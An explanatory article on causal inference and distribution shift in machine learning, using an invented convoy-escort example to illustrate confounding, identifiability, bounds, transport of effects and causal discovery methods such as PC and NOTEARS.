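# Can machine learning systems be relied on to judge cause and effect when conditions change?

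## What prediction, causation and distribution shift mean

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples instead of hand-written rules. The resulting software, called a learned system, takes in a description of a case (a scan, a patient's record, a route and a departure time) and returns a prediction, such as the probability of relapse or of attack. People usually want a prediction to help them make a decision, and most decisions depend on what an action would cause. A system can estimate almost perfectly how often attackers hit escorted convoys and still be wrong about whether an escort raises or lowers the chance of a hit. Statisticians, epidemiologists and computer scientists share a vocabulary for describing this difference between prediction and causation, and for describing what happens when a system runs under conditions unlike those it learned from.

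### What a test score covers

Developers build a learned system from past cases whose right answers, or labels, they know. They run a function with adjustable numbers, or parameters, on those cases, measure how far its outputs are from the labels, and use an algorithm to adjust the parameters until the average error is small. They want the error to be small over the whole population of cases. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that nobody can compute this population error, so developers minimise the error on their sample and hope that it approximates the population error.

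Developers test whether a system works on new cases by using data they held back from training. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes the usual three-way split. Developers use the training set to fit the system's parameters, the validation set to check during training whether it has begun to memorise its examples, and the test set only at the end, to measure its performance on new cases. If they reuse the test set in the next round of development, information about it influences their choices, and the score is no longer realistic.

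Even a clean test set usually comes from the same source as the training set. The theorems that justify relying on a test score assume that every case, old or new, is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, meaning one fixed set of frequencies for all combinations of inputs and labels. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, conclude that, strictly speaking, a statistical model's predictions are accurate only under identical experimental conditions. In practice, some systems stay accurate when conditions change, but nobody can count on this without testing it, because good test accuracy is evidence only about conditions like those tested.

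Dive into Deep Learning describes a real startup that wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The startup had samples from patients, but healthy older men were hard to recruit, so it took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption, and a test set from the same samples would also have given a near-perfect score. Age in these data is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in training data but has no lasting connection to it. In a clinic, the error might go unnoticed for a long time because new cases arrive without labels.

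### Seeing, acting and imagining otherwise

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels. The first, seeing, covers what an observation implies about something else, such as how likely a disease is given a symptom. The second, acting, covers what would happen if someone did something, such as whether a headache would go if they took aspirin. The third, imagining otherwise, covers what would have happened if the past had been different, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped the headache. Answering a question requires information from the same level or a higher one. In an example from Schölkopf and colleagues, people with open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing the umbrellas does not stop the rain.

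Acting and imagining otherwise are easier to confuse. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, illustrate the difference with a bet in which you are offered $10,000 for calling a coin flip, call heads and lose. Calling tails would have won you $10,000 on that flip, but switching to tails for the next one gains you nothing on average. Second-level answers, about acting, are nearly always averages like this, because we see only one of the possible outcomes for each person or convoy. The average effect can be zero even when the effects on individuals are not. In an example from Hernán and Robins's textbook, also called *Causal Inference* (2024), half of a family of 20 would die with a heart transplant and half would die without one, so the average effect is zero, yet the transplant would kill six of them and save six others.

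Many useful predictions need only the first level, association. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) argue in *Precision psychiatry* that a model can estimate a patient's risk using variables that don't cause the outcome. They were responding to other psychiatric researchers' claim that prediction models without causal content might be futile or even harmful, which they called overstated. Their argument seems right as long as the decision based on the prediction doesn't change the outcome being predicted. For example, someone who sees umbrellas can sensibly take a coat, because taking it doesn't affect whether it rains.

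### A causal model of 400 convoys

A causal model describes which variables directly affect which others, and how, in enough detail to compute the results of actions. It includes a causal graph, which has a dot for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no path of arrows leading from a variable back to itself. For each variable, the model also has a rule that gives the probability of each value based on the variables with arrows into it.

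In an invented example, an army has records of 400 supply convoys. The records list the threat level on each route, whether the convoy had an armed escort, and whether attackers hit it. Officers send most of their escorts to the dangerous routes.

| Share of convoys hit (invented figures) | Escorted | Not escorted |
|---|---|---|
| High-threat routes | 32 of 160 (20%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Low-threat routes | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 8 of 160 (5%) |
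| All routes pooled | 33 of 200 (16.5%) | 24 of 200 (12%) |
| Adjusted for threat | 11.25% | 22.5% |

Escorts look harmful when the records are pooled, but they halve the risk on each kind of route. Pooling reverses the apparent effect because 160 of the 200 escorted convoys took dangerous roads, compared with 40 of the 200 unescorted ones. Threat level is a confounder, which is a common cause of an action and an outcome. A confounder makes the two correlate even when the action has no effect. The graph has three arrows, from threat to escort, from threat to hit, and from escort to hit.

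An intervention, written do(X = x), means setting a variable to a value by acting on the system, as opposed to observing that it has that value. In the graph it removes the arrows into X and leaves the rest alone. Under do(escort = yes), every convoy gets an escort whatever its route. Seeing and acting then differ in one place in the arithmetic. Both average the 20% and the 2.5%, but observation weights them by the routes that escorted convoys happened to take, and intervention by the routes that all convoys take:

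P(hit | escort) = 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2.5% = 16.5%

P(hit | do(escort)) = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2.5% = 11.25%

The second sum, for convoys without an escort, gives 22.5%. Pearl writes the general formula for a common cause Z as P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) P(Z), summed over the values of Z. Analysts call using this formula "adjusting for Z".

A commander who mistook the pooled rates for causal effects and withdrew all escorts should expect to lose 90 of 400 convoys. Escorting every convoy, if the army had enough troops, would reduce the expected loss to 45. The difference of 45 convoys is the commander's regret, which *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) defines as the shortfall in expected results compared with the best policy.

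The same reversal occurs in real data. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (Glymour, 2026) describes a 1986 comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery cleared a larger share of the small stones than a less aggressive procedure did (93.1% against 86.7%) and a larger share of the large ones (73.0% against 68.8%), but a smaller share overall (78.0% against 82.6%). Doctors had favoured the less aggressive procedure for small stones, which are easier to treat.

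An analyst should not adjust for every variable in the file. If escorts work partly by letting convoys drive faster, then speed is a mediator, a variable on the path from the action to the outcome, and comparing only convoys of equal speed hides part of the benefit. For the same reason, adjusting for cholesterol makes exercise look less protective against heart attacks.

Selection bias is a false association that arises when the cause and the outcome are both related to which cases get recorded. Glymour gives the example of early COVID-19 studies that relied on people who had been tested. Health workers got tests because of their job, while many others got them because they were ill enough to be in hospital. Among people tested, health workers therefore had milder disease, which made their job look protective. Convoy files would mislead in the same way if escorts always filed a report but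 unescorted convoys filed one only after an attack. The files would then show an attack on every unescorted convoy they included.

The 11.25% also rests on the assumption that threat is the only common cause. If officers also favoured convoys with experienced drivers, the adjusted figure would be wrong too. Pearl points out that a graph like this one, in which arrows join every pair of variables, has no testable implications, so no pattern in the 400 records could expose the error. Support for the assumption has to come from knowing how officers assign escorts. An effect is identifiable when one can compute it from the available kind of data, given the stated causal assumptions. Predictive accuracy cannot replace those assumptions. *Everything Is Prediction* concedes this while arguing for prediction, and a mathematical proof supports it. Causal discovery, inferring from data which variables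 affect which, needs assumptions of its own and, according to Schölkopf and colleagues, often needs data from several environments or from experiments.

Random assignment avoids the problem. When a coin toss determines who has an escort, nothing that affects attacks can also affect the toss, and the two groups are alike on average in everything, including what nobody recorded. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, call randomised trials the gold standard for this reason.

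### When conditions change

Suppose the army begins assigning escorts by coin toss, while the roads and the enemy stay the same. About 100 convoys now fall into each of the four groups. Attackers hit around 11.25% of the escorted convoys and 22.5% of the others. A predictor trained on the old records, with only the escort as its input, still predicts 16.5% for escorted convoys and 12% for the others, so it ranks the safer convoys as more dangerous. The association between escorts and attacks has reversed, although the effect of an escort has not changed.

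This is a distribution shift: a difference between the conditions that produced the training data and those in which the system is used. A causal model shows where the difference lies, because it breaks the overall frequencies into parts:

P(threat, escort, hit) = P(threat) × P(escort | threat) × P(hit | threat, escort)

The coin toss replaced only the middle part. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, classify shifts by the part that changes, and reserve "structural drift" for changes that add or remove an arrow. The coin toss is structural drift because it removed the arrow from threat to escort. Escorting 60% of high-threat convoys instead of 80% would keep every arrow and change only the rule for assigning escorts. *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) gives a hospital example of this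 kind of change, in which two places have the same graph but different policies for admission to intensive care.

Most of the machine learning literature names shifts by what happens to a system's inputs and outcomes, and three kinds matter most.

Changed inputs, or covariate shift, means that the mix of cases changes while the probability of the outcome for a given case stays the same. In the causal model, something upstream of the outcome has changed. For a predictor that sees both threat and escort, the coin toss is a shift of this kind, and the predictor's four rates all stay correct. Its estimates of those rates may be imprecise, though. The 2.5% for escorted convoys on quiet roads rests on a single hit, and an error there would now matter more because those convoys have gone from a tenth of the traffic to a quarter.

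Label shift, a change in how often each outcome occurs, is the natural description when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. Suppose a detector flags 90% of road stretches with a buried bomb and 10% of clear ones (invented figures again). If 200 stretches in 1,000 hold a bomb, 180 of the detector's 260 alarms are real, or 69%. If the enemy lays a tenth as many bombs, 18 of its 116 alarms are real, or about 16%. Bombs still disturb the earth as they did before, so an analyst who knows the new frequency can correct the probabilities with Bayes' rule.

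In concept shift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes, so the same inputs now carry different odds of the outcome. In causal terms, this usually means that the rule producing the outcome has changed. For example, attackers might switch to a weapon against which escorts are useless. All four rates in the table could then be wrong, and the new rates could not be worked out from the old records. According to *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), existing methods can partly correct the first two kinds of shift, but under concept shift neither standard transfer of a trained system nor the usual adaptation methods can guarantee that the system still works.

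Which of the three kinds a shift belongs to depends on what the system can observe. For a predictor without the threat level, the coin toss is a changed relation, because the odds of a hit given an escort have changed. A change in the confounder alone can have the same result. If three quarters of the routes become dangerous instead of half, and officers assign escorts by their old habits, the pooled hit rates become 18.7% with an escort and 20% without, so the association flips again. Escorts still halve the risk within each threat level, but their average benefit grows from 11.25 percentage points to about 15.6, because more convoys now travel where escorts reduce the risk most. Barboza and colleagues derive the general result that when a confounder's frequency shifts, the effect at each of its values stays fixed while the average effect can change.

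*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows that when there is a hidden confounder, inputs, outcome frequencies and the relation between them can all change at once. In the paper's simulation, the outcome rises with the input inside every environment, yet a regression on the pooled data slopes downwards. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) reports that changed inputs dominate in images, where people label the same picture the same way everywhere, whereas changed relations are common in tables of records, because records leave out variables that matter. Convoy files are tables of records, so changed relations may be common in them too.

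Using a system can also change the conditions it operates in. Dive into Deep Learning describes a lender who finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers and starts lending based on footwear. Soon everyone applies in Oxfords without having become more creditworthy. Similarly, a commander who assigns escorts based on a predictor's output changes the rule by which escorts were assigned in its training data.

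Richens and Everitt name two distribution shifts that interventions on a causal model do not naturally represent: selection bias and a change in the set of variables. Castro and colleagues also treat selection separately because it changes how people collected the data, not the process that generated them.

### The questions an evaluator must ask, in order

Bashir and colleagues say that a causal study should first ask the causal question, then establish that the effect is identifiable, and only then analyse the data. Someone judging a finished system can follow the same order and extend it to how the system is used. The order matters because a good answer to a later question cannot make up for a bad answer to an earlier one.

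1. What decision will the output serve, and does that decision need seeing, acting or imagining otherwise? A forecast may be enough, and then accuracy under the conditions of use is most of what matters.
2. If the decision needs an effect, can the available data give it? This takes the story of the data: who chose the actions and why, what nobody recorded, and which cases never reached the file.
3. Does the system itself get causes right, or does it run on shortcuts? It should respond correctly when the context changes the meaning of a cue, and when several causes act together.
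4. Which parts of the causal model could differ in use, and has anyone measured performance under those differences? Abstention belongs here as well, meaning that the system declines to answer when the evidence does not support an answer.
5. What will people do with the output? A decision support system gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to a person who decides, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can turn that person's decision into a formality.

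## Checking whether the data can answer a causal question

Once an evaluator knows that a decision depends on an effect, the first check is whether that effect is identifiable. If two values of the effect fit the data and assumptions equally well, collecting more of the same data or using a better algorithm won't show which is correct, so there is little point in judging the software before this check.

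### One file, two possible worlds

Suppose a file has two columns, X and Y. They match in every row, with 1 in half the rows and 0 in the rest. A system can learn to predict Y from X without error, but a decision about whether to set X to 1 depends on what Y would be if someone did so.

A data file might have two columns, X and Y, that always match and are each 1 in half the rows. X could cause Y, as a switch turns on a lamp, or a hidden coin toss could set both, with neither affecting the other. If X causes Y, setting X to 1 would always make Y 1, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1. If the coin sets both, Y would still depend on the coin after X is set to 1, so the probability is 0.5. Both explanations produce the same data, so more rows would not show which is correct.

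The file does rule out some answers. In half of the rows X was already 1, so setting it to 1 changes nothing, and Y is 1. In the other half X was 0, and nobody saw what Y would have been with X at 1. It might have been 1 in all of those cases, in none, or in some fraction of them. The answer therefore lies between 0.5 and 1. No narrower range is safe, because the coin gives 0.5, the switch gives 1, and a world that mixes the two gives anything in between. The same reasoning sets limits for any action x and outcome y:

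P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

P(x, y) is the share of cases with both the action and the outcome, and 1 − P(x) is the share without the action.

Knowing the causal graph does not always help. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021), Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues constructed two models with the same graph, in which X affects Y and a hidden variable affects both. The models produce identical data, yet P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1/8 in one and 5/8 in the other. These are the two ends of the range that the formula above gives for their data, so the graph does not narrow the range here.

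### The causal hierarchy theorem

These examples are typical. Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem concerns the three levels of seeing, acting and imagining otherwise. It shows that for almost all causal models, even complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the next level open. "Almost all" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models has zero probability of being an exception.

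A theorem shows that for every causal model, there is another that produces the same observations but in which actions have different effects. If the variables depend on one another, the proof builds a second model in which a single hidden variable sets all of them with the same frequencies, so that no variable in the data affects any other. If the variables are independent, the proof adds a dependence that leaves the frequencies unchanged. The theorem assumes little more than that causes come in some order in time, and no amount of data, computing time or memory can remove the limit it establishes.

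The theorem guarantees only that some causal questions, not all, can't be answered from the data alone. In parts of physics and molecular biology, scientists also know the mechanisms, so they can compute the effects directly.

Experimental data may not be enough to determine, after something has gone wrong, whether a different action would have prevented it. Suppose a randomised trial finds that a treatment makes no difference, with half of the patients surviving either way. One patient took it and died. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models that both match the trial. In one, the patient would have died anyway, and in the other, the patient would have lived without the treatment. An inquiry into whether an escort would have saved a particular convoy faces the same difficulty, even with perfect experimental data. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*,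 prove that no statistical test can verify an assumption strong enough to make such questions answerable from experimental data in general.

Neural networks can approximate any function, but even a very large one cannot recover the causal model from observations alone. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with neural causal models, in which a neural network serves as the rule for each variable and random numbers stand in for whatever the data leave out. Such models can represent every causal model that the theorem covers, at all three levels. But training on observations does not pick out the right one, because many parameter settings reproduce the observations and disagree about the effects. In the paper's simulations, an ordinary generative model that took P(y | x) for the effect fitted the data better as the sample grew. Its estimate of the effect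 still stayed wrong in all but one of the four test graphs, the one where seeing and acting give the same answer.

Neural networks can carry out the identification check if someone supplies the causal graph. Xia and colleagues train two networks to fit the data while respecting the graph, pushing one towards the largest possible effect and the other towards the smallest. If both produce the same value, the effect is identifiable and that value is the answer. If a gap remains, the data and the graph are not enough to determine the effect. Across eight test graphs, the gap shrank towards zero in the four where the effect is identifiable and stayed wide in the other four. However, any error in the graph carries over to the method's results. In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) list further obstacles: training is difficult with many variables, raw data such as images aren't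 already divided into causal variables, and people often can't specify the full graph. They extend the method to images by grouping low-level variables into larger ones.

### Ways to a valid answer

Data alone are not enough to answer a causal question, so assumptions are also needed. In a causal graph, a missing arrow from one variable to another expresses the assumption that the first does not directly affect the second. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting an expression that contains do( ) as one that contains only observed frequencies, wherever the graph permits it. In *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, Shpitser and Pearl (2008) characterise completely which causal questions can be answered this way, so an algorithm can decide from a graph whether an effect is identifiable. Machine learning helps mainly with the next step, estimation. Pearl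 (2022) said in an interview that it excels at estimating a quantity once someone has derived the formula, but is "almost helpless" at deriving it.

An evaluator can ask a developer which method they use to infer the causal effect from the data, then look for signs that the method's assumptions don't hold.

A randomised experiment removes confounding only if the experimenters follow the random assignment, and the comparison is fair only if they record outcomes equally well in both groups. In a trial of convoy escorts, warning signs are officers who override the assignment for convoys they worry about, or reports that go missing more often in one group. Escorting one convoy must also not change the risk to others. If attackers let escorted convoys pass and wait for the next one without an escort, the trial will show a large benefit, even though escorting every convoy might prevent no attacks.

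**Adjustment for confounders.** The adjustment formula follows from the do-calculus in three lines:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x))

= Σ P(y | do(x), z) P(z), because the action does not affect z

= Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), because within each level of z nothing else links action and outcome except the effect itself

The last line requires records of enough variables to block every path that runs through a common cause. It also requires cases with and without the action at every level of z. If every convoy on a dangerous road had an escort, the formula includes a rate that nobody has observed. Hidden confounding is harder to spot, but we can test for it with an outcome that the action cannot influence. Escorts can't prevent engine failures before departure, so if escorted convoys had fewer of these failures than unescorted convoys at the same threat level, the two groups differ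 in something that the adjustment missed.

**Front-door path.** An analyst who lacks the confounder can sometimes use a variable in the middle of the causal path instead. Suppose nobody recorded the threat level, but escorts protect convoys only by jamming the radio signals that set off bombs, and the records show whether a jammer was running. The analyst first measures how escorts change the chance of a running jammer, then how a running jammer changes the chance of a hit among convoys with the same escort status, and joins the two steps:

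P(y | do(x)) = Σₘ P(m | x) Σₓ′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′)

In an invented example, half of all convoys have escorts, and a jammer runs in 90% of escorted convoys and 10% of unescorted ones. With a jammer running, attackers hit 12% of escorted and 4% of unescorted convoys. Without one, they hit 30% and 10%. Overall, they hit 13.8% of escorted convoys and 9.4% of unescorted ones. Averaged over escort status, the hit rate is 8% with a jammer and 20% without, so escorting every convoy would give a rate of 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 20% = 9.2%, compared with 18.8% for escorting none. The calculation fails if escorts also protect convoys in another way, such as by returning fire, or if crews switch on the jammer when they sense danger.

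**Instrument.** An instrument is something that changes how often people take the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and shares no cause with the outcome. Breakdowns in the escort company's garage might qualify. Suppose that on normal days 70% of convoys have escorts and 15% are hit by attackers, while on breakdown days 30% have escorts and 19% are hit. The escort rate is 40 points higher on normal days and the hit rate is 4 points lower, which suggests that an escort lowers the risk by 4/40, or 10 percentage points. Xia and colleagues nonetheless count the instrument among the graphs that do not identify the effect, because the division needs one more assumption. One such assumption is that a breakdown never causes a convoy to get an escort. The 10 points are then the average effect for convoys whose escort depended on the garage, which may not be the convoys a commander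 cares about. An evaluator should be suspicious if breakdowns cluster in weeks of heavy fighting. If breakdowns barely change the escort rate, dividing by that small change magnifies any error.

**Bounds.** An analyst who trusts none of these assumptions can still report the range from the formula for limits. For the 400 convoys, the hit rate would be between 8.25% and 58.25% if every convoy had an escort, and between 6% and 56% if none did. Escorting could therefore lower the hit rate by as much as 47.75 percentage points or raise it by as much as 52.25. When the action and outcome are both yes-or-no, this range is always 100 points wide and includes zero, so observational data without assumptions can never rule out that the action has no effect. Even these limits require accurate records and no selection of cases. Weak assumptions narrow them. For example, an analyst who is sure that an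 escort never makes any convoy less safe can rule out an increase in the hit rate.

**Sensitivity analysis** measures how wrong the assumptions behind an adjusted estimate must be to overturn it. Suppose officers gave escorts to convoys with better drivers, so that at the same threat level and with the same protection, attackers would hit the convoys that went unescorted 1.5 times as often as those that had escorts. The corrected hit rates are then 12.75% if every convoy is escorted and 17% if none is, so the benefit of escorts shrinks from 11.25 percentage points to 4.25. If the ratio is 2, both rates are 14.25% and the benefit disappears. Inexperience could produce that ratio only if it at least doubled a convoy's risk. People who know the drivers can judge whether that is plausible, whereas they could not judge a bare claim that there is no hidden confounding. The analysis fails if the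 analyst chooses the range of plausible ratios only for convenience.

### Carrying an effect to a new population

An effect that is valid where someone measured it may have a different size elsewhere. Pearl argues that nobody can expect a system to perform well in a changed environment unless someone has located the changes, and that associations are not enough for that. If the change lies in how common each value of z is, a short formula carries the effect over. Stars mark the new population:

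P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The formula keeps the effects at each level of z from the old population and weights them by how common each level is in the new one. It holds under four conditions:

- The old data give valid effects at each level of z, from an experiment or from an adjustment that can be defended.
- At each level of z, the action works the same way in both populations, so z captures every difference that matters for the outcome.
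- The action does not change z. Threat level on a route qualifies, but convoy speed would not if escorts affect it.
- Every level of z that occurs in the new population also occurred in the old one, and someone has measured how common each level is now.

Suppose the army of the convoy example moves to a sector where 80% of routes are high-threat instead of half. The hit rates per threat level stay as they were:

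P*(hit | do(escort)) = 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2.5% = 16.5%

P*(hit | do(no escort)) = 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%

Escorts now prevent 16.5 hits per 100 convoys instead of 11.25, so a planner who used the old average would undervalue them by about a third. The 16.5% also equals the old pooled rate for escorted convoys, but only by coincidence, because 80% of those convoys had travelled on high-threat routes. The old pooled rate for unescorted convoys was 12%, which would understate the current danger of travelling without an escort by 21 percentage points.

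Most of the risk in this calculation comes from the second condition, which fails if the enemy in the new sector has weapons that defeat escorts. A small trial in that sector could show whether the condition holds.

### Whether learning from data stops at association

In 2018, Pearl argued from the hierarchy that machine learning systems cannot reason about actions and experiments because they work almost entirely at the level of association. He also held that human-level AI cannot come from learning without a causal model. He argued that a cleverer objective would not help as long as the system still optimises some property of its observed data.

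The theorem supports Pearl's argument when the data are passive measurements of the system in question. A network of any size trained only on the 400 convoy records cannot find the effect of an escort from them. But some training data contain information from the level of the hierarchy that a causal question requires. A medical report that patients randomly assigned to a drug recovered sooner records an intervention. A sentence such as "officers send escorts to the dangerous roads" supplies an arrow of the causal graph. A system can also act and observe the results, and Pearl accepts that randomised trials and planning systems that act obtain knowledge of interventions. His argument is therefore too broad when applied to systems that learn from text or from their own actions.

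*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a learner can gain from studying other people's experiments. The researchers trained an agent to imitate an expert that first intervened on each of five variables and then used what it had found to raise one of them. In the training examples, variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly. In the test, D was the main route to raising E. The agent ran its experiments, found the new link and earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's strategy more closely than they matched any simple rule based on correlations. The agent had learned from passive data how to find causes, but it still had to intervene during the test. The result is therefore consistent with the theorem, and it offers little reassurance about a system that reads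 a fixed file and cannot experiment.

It is also unclear whether language models do more than repeat causal claims. Lampinen and colleagues quote Willig and colleagues' view that the models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data", and answer it with a 70-billion-parameter model that applied experimental strategies to new cases after a few worked examples with explanations. Even accurate recitation would be useful to a decision-maker if the claim applied to the case at hand, but that condition is demanding. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) proves that observations without causal assumptions are not enough to determine an effect, and neither are causal assumptions without the right observed frequencies. For example, a model that has correctly learned that escorts halve the risk to convoys still can't accurately estimate how many they would save in a sector if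 it has the wrong threat levels.

Putting experiments into the training data also does not ensure that a model will use them. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained small language models on artificial worlds in which a hidden confounder made X and Y correlate negatively although X raised Y. When the prompt contained only observational records, increasing the share of interventional examples in training made the predicted effects larger but did not improve their direction. Models trained entirely on interventional examples reversed the direction in 29 of the 50 worlds compared. This is expected, because such a prompt leaves the effect unidentified. But even when half of the records in the prompt came from interventions on X, the model reversed the direction in 19 worlds and got it right in only 18. When the prompt contained only intervention records, a model trained on such prompts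 was right in 41 worlds.

Deleting the observational records from the mixed prompts restored the correct direction in 7 of 9 worlds without retraining, so the model had the ability, but the misleading correlation had suppressed it. Xun's largest model had 0.93 billion parameters, far fewer than Lampinen's, and these numbers don't predict how a leading commercial system would behave. An evaluator can still show such a system the trial results alone, then add the confounded records and check whether its answer changes sign. Separate tests are needed to determine whether language models notice when the data can't answer a question.

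## Learning causes and effects from data

Two kinds of algorithm are designed to draw causal conclusions from a table of numbers. Causal discovery algorithms search for the arrows of the causal graph. Effect estimators assume the graph, or use another assumption in its place, and calculate how much an action changes an outcome. Developers of both kinds have reported strong results, mostly on simulated data, but several of those results turned out to depend on how the data was simulated.

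### Finding arrows with independence tests

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, searches for pairs of variables that are independent, meaning that knowing one does not help to predict the other. Suppose an army records whether each convoy had a breakdown, met a roadblock and arrived late. In this invented example, breakdowns and roadblocks each affect 20% of convoys, independently of each other, and a convoy is late if it has either. PC then works as follows:

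1. It draws a line between every pair of variables.
2. Breakdowns are equally common with and without roadblocks, so it deletes the line between those two.
3. Breakdowns go with lateness even among convoys that met no roadblock, so that line stays. The line between roadblock and lateness stays for the same reason.
4. Breakdown and roadblock now each have a line to lateness but none to each other. They were independent without any need to compare equally late convoys, so PC draws an arrow from each of them into lateness.

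Step 4 works because looking only at cases with the same value of a common effect creates an association between its causes. Among late convoys, 20% of those with a breakdown also met a roadblock, but all of those without a breakdown did, because something must have delayed them. If lateness had instead caused both breakdowns and roadblocks, or had come between them in a causal chain, the two would correlate overall but be independent among equally late convoys.

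Chains and forks leave PC without arrows. Suppose rain makes roads muddy and mud delays convoys. Rain and delay correlate, but not among convoys on equally muddy roads, so PC deletes their line and leaves rain – mud – delay. Three graphs fit this pattern: a chain from rain to delay, a chain from delay to rain, and a fork in which mud causes both. With r, m and d for rain, mud and delay, the graphs break up the frequencies in three ways that are always equal:

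P(r) P(m | r) P(d | m) = P(d) P(m | d) P(r | m) = P(m) P(r | m) P(d | m)

These three graphs can produce exactly the same frequencies, so they form what statisticians call a Markov equivalence class. PC cannot choose among them because it uses only the columns of numbers, whereas people also know that late convoys do not cause rain. The choice matters for decisions because gravel on the roads would speed up convoys if mud causes delay, but not if delay causes mud.

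PC also assumes that no two variables share an unrecorded cause. Suppose unrecorded storms both delay convoys and cut their radio contact. Lost contact then correlates with lateness but not with breakdowns, so PC draws an arrow from lost contact to lateness. A commander who trusted that arrow would buy better radios, which would not reduce the delays.

Its other main assumption is faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the graph makes them so, never because two influences cancel. The 400 convoy records from the earlier example come close to breaking it. The protection that escorts give and the danger of the roads they travel nearly cancel in the pooled hit rates (16.5% with an escort, 12% without). Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five, so a standard test at the 5% level does not reject independence, and PC deletes the line between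 escort and hit. Each still has a line to threat, and PC turns both lines into arrows pointing to threat. The resulting graph wrongly shows that escorts have no effect on hits and that hits make roads dangerous. With ten times as many records in the same proportions, PC would avoid this error by keeping all three lines, but it would add no arrows, so the effect of escorts would still be unknown.

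Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) point out in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that faithfulness is untestable. Other methods replace it with assumptions about the form of the relationships. LiNGAM, for example, can determine the direction of every arrow if all effects are linear, the random noise does not follow a bell curve and there are no hidden common causes.

### Searching for the best-fitting graph

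Score-based methods rate each candidate graph by how well it fits the data, usually with a penalty for each arrow, and look for the graph with the best score. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, but ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸, so trying them all is impractical. Older methods such as GES therefore add or remove one arrow at a time as long as the score improves.

Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, turned the search into a problem that standard optimisation software can solve. Their method, NOTEARS, assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. It puts the weights in a table W, where a weight of zero means no arrow, and adjusts them all at once to solve this problem for n rows and d variables:

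minimise (1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ Σ |wᵢⱼ|, subject to tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

The first term is the squared error when the method predicts each variable from its supposed causes, and the second penalises arrows. The constraint rules out loops. W∘W contains the squared weights, and the trace of its exponential adds up every route from a variable back to itself. For two variables with weights a and b in opposite directions, the constraint becomes e^|ab| + e^−|ab| − 2 = 0, which holds only if a or b is zero. At the end, NOTEARS deletes the weights close to zero.

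Reisach and colleagues explained why NOTEARS recovered simulated graphs so well. In typical simulations, each variable inherits the variation of its causes and adds its own noise, so variance tends to grow along the arrows. Methods that minimise squared error, such as NOTEARS, can use this pattern to orient the arrows. Suppose A has variance 1 and B equals A plus independent noise of variance 1, so B has variance 2. Under the graph A → B, the unexplained variance is 1 for A and 1 for B, a total of 2. Under B → A, it is 2 for B and 0.5 for A, a total of 2.5, so the method correctly picks A → B. Recording A in millimetres instead of centimetres raises its variance to 100. The totals become 100 + 1 = 101 for A → B and 2 + 50 = 52 for B → A, so the method now picks B → A, which is wrong.

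Reisach and colleagues tested this on simulated graphs with 10 to 50 variables and 1,000 rows of data. On average, variance was higher at the end than at the start of more than 94% of directed paths. A crude method, which sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it, did as well as NOTEARS. When the researchers standardised the data by rescaling every variable to variance 1, NOTEARS did far worse. PC does not depend on units in this way. In a real dataset on protein signalling, variance rose along only 57% of paths, close to the 50% expected by chance, so a method that relies on this pattern gains little there. Even after standardising, the researchers could still orient simulated chains better than chance from the pattern of correlations, so standardising does not make a simulated test reliable.

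### Discovery where someone knows the graph

In a much larger comparison, *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 discovery methods on 1,200 simulated causal models: 1,000 random ones, 100 that imitate everyday operations such as hospital care, and 100 built around scientific formulas. The table gives F1 scores for some of the methods. F1 is 1 if a method finds every arrow and adds no false ones, and 0 if it finds no true arrows. The control puts the variables in random order and regresses each on those before it.

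| F1, observational data only | Random models | Everyday operations | Scientific formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-order control | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| NOTEARS | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| PC | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| GIES (a relative of GES) | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| FoundCause | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.52 |

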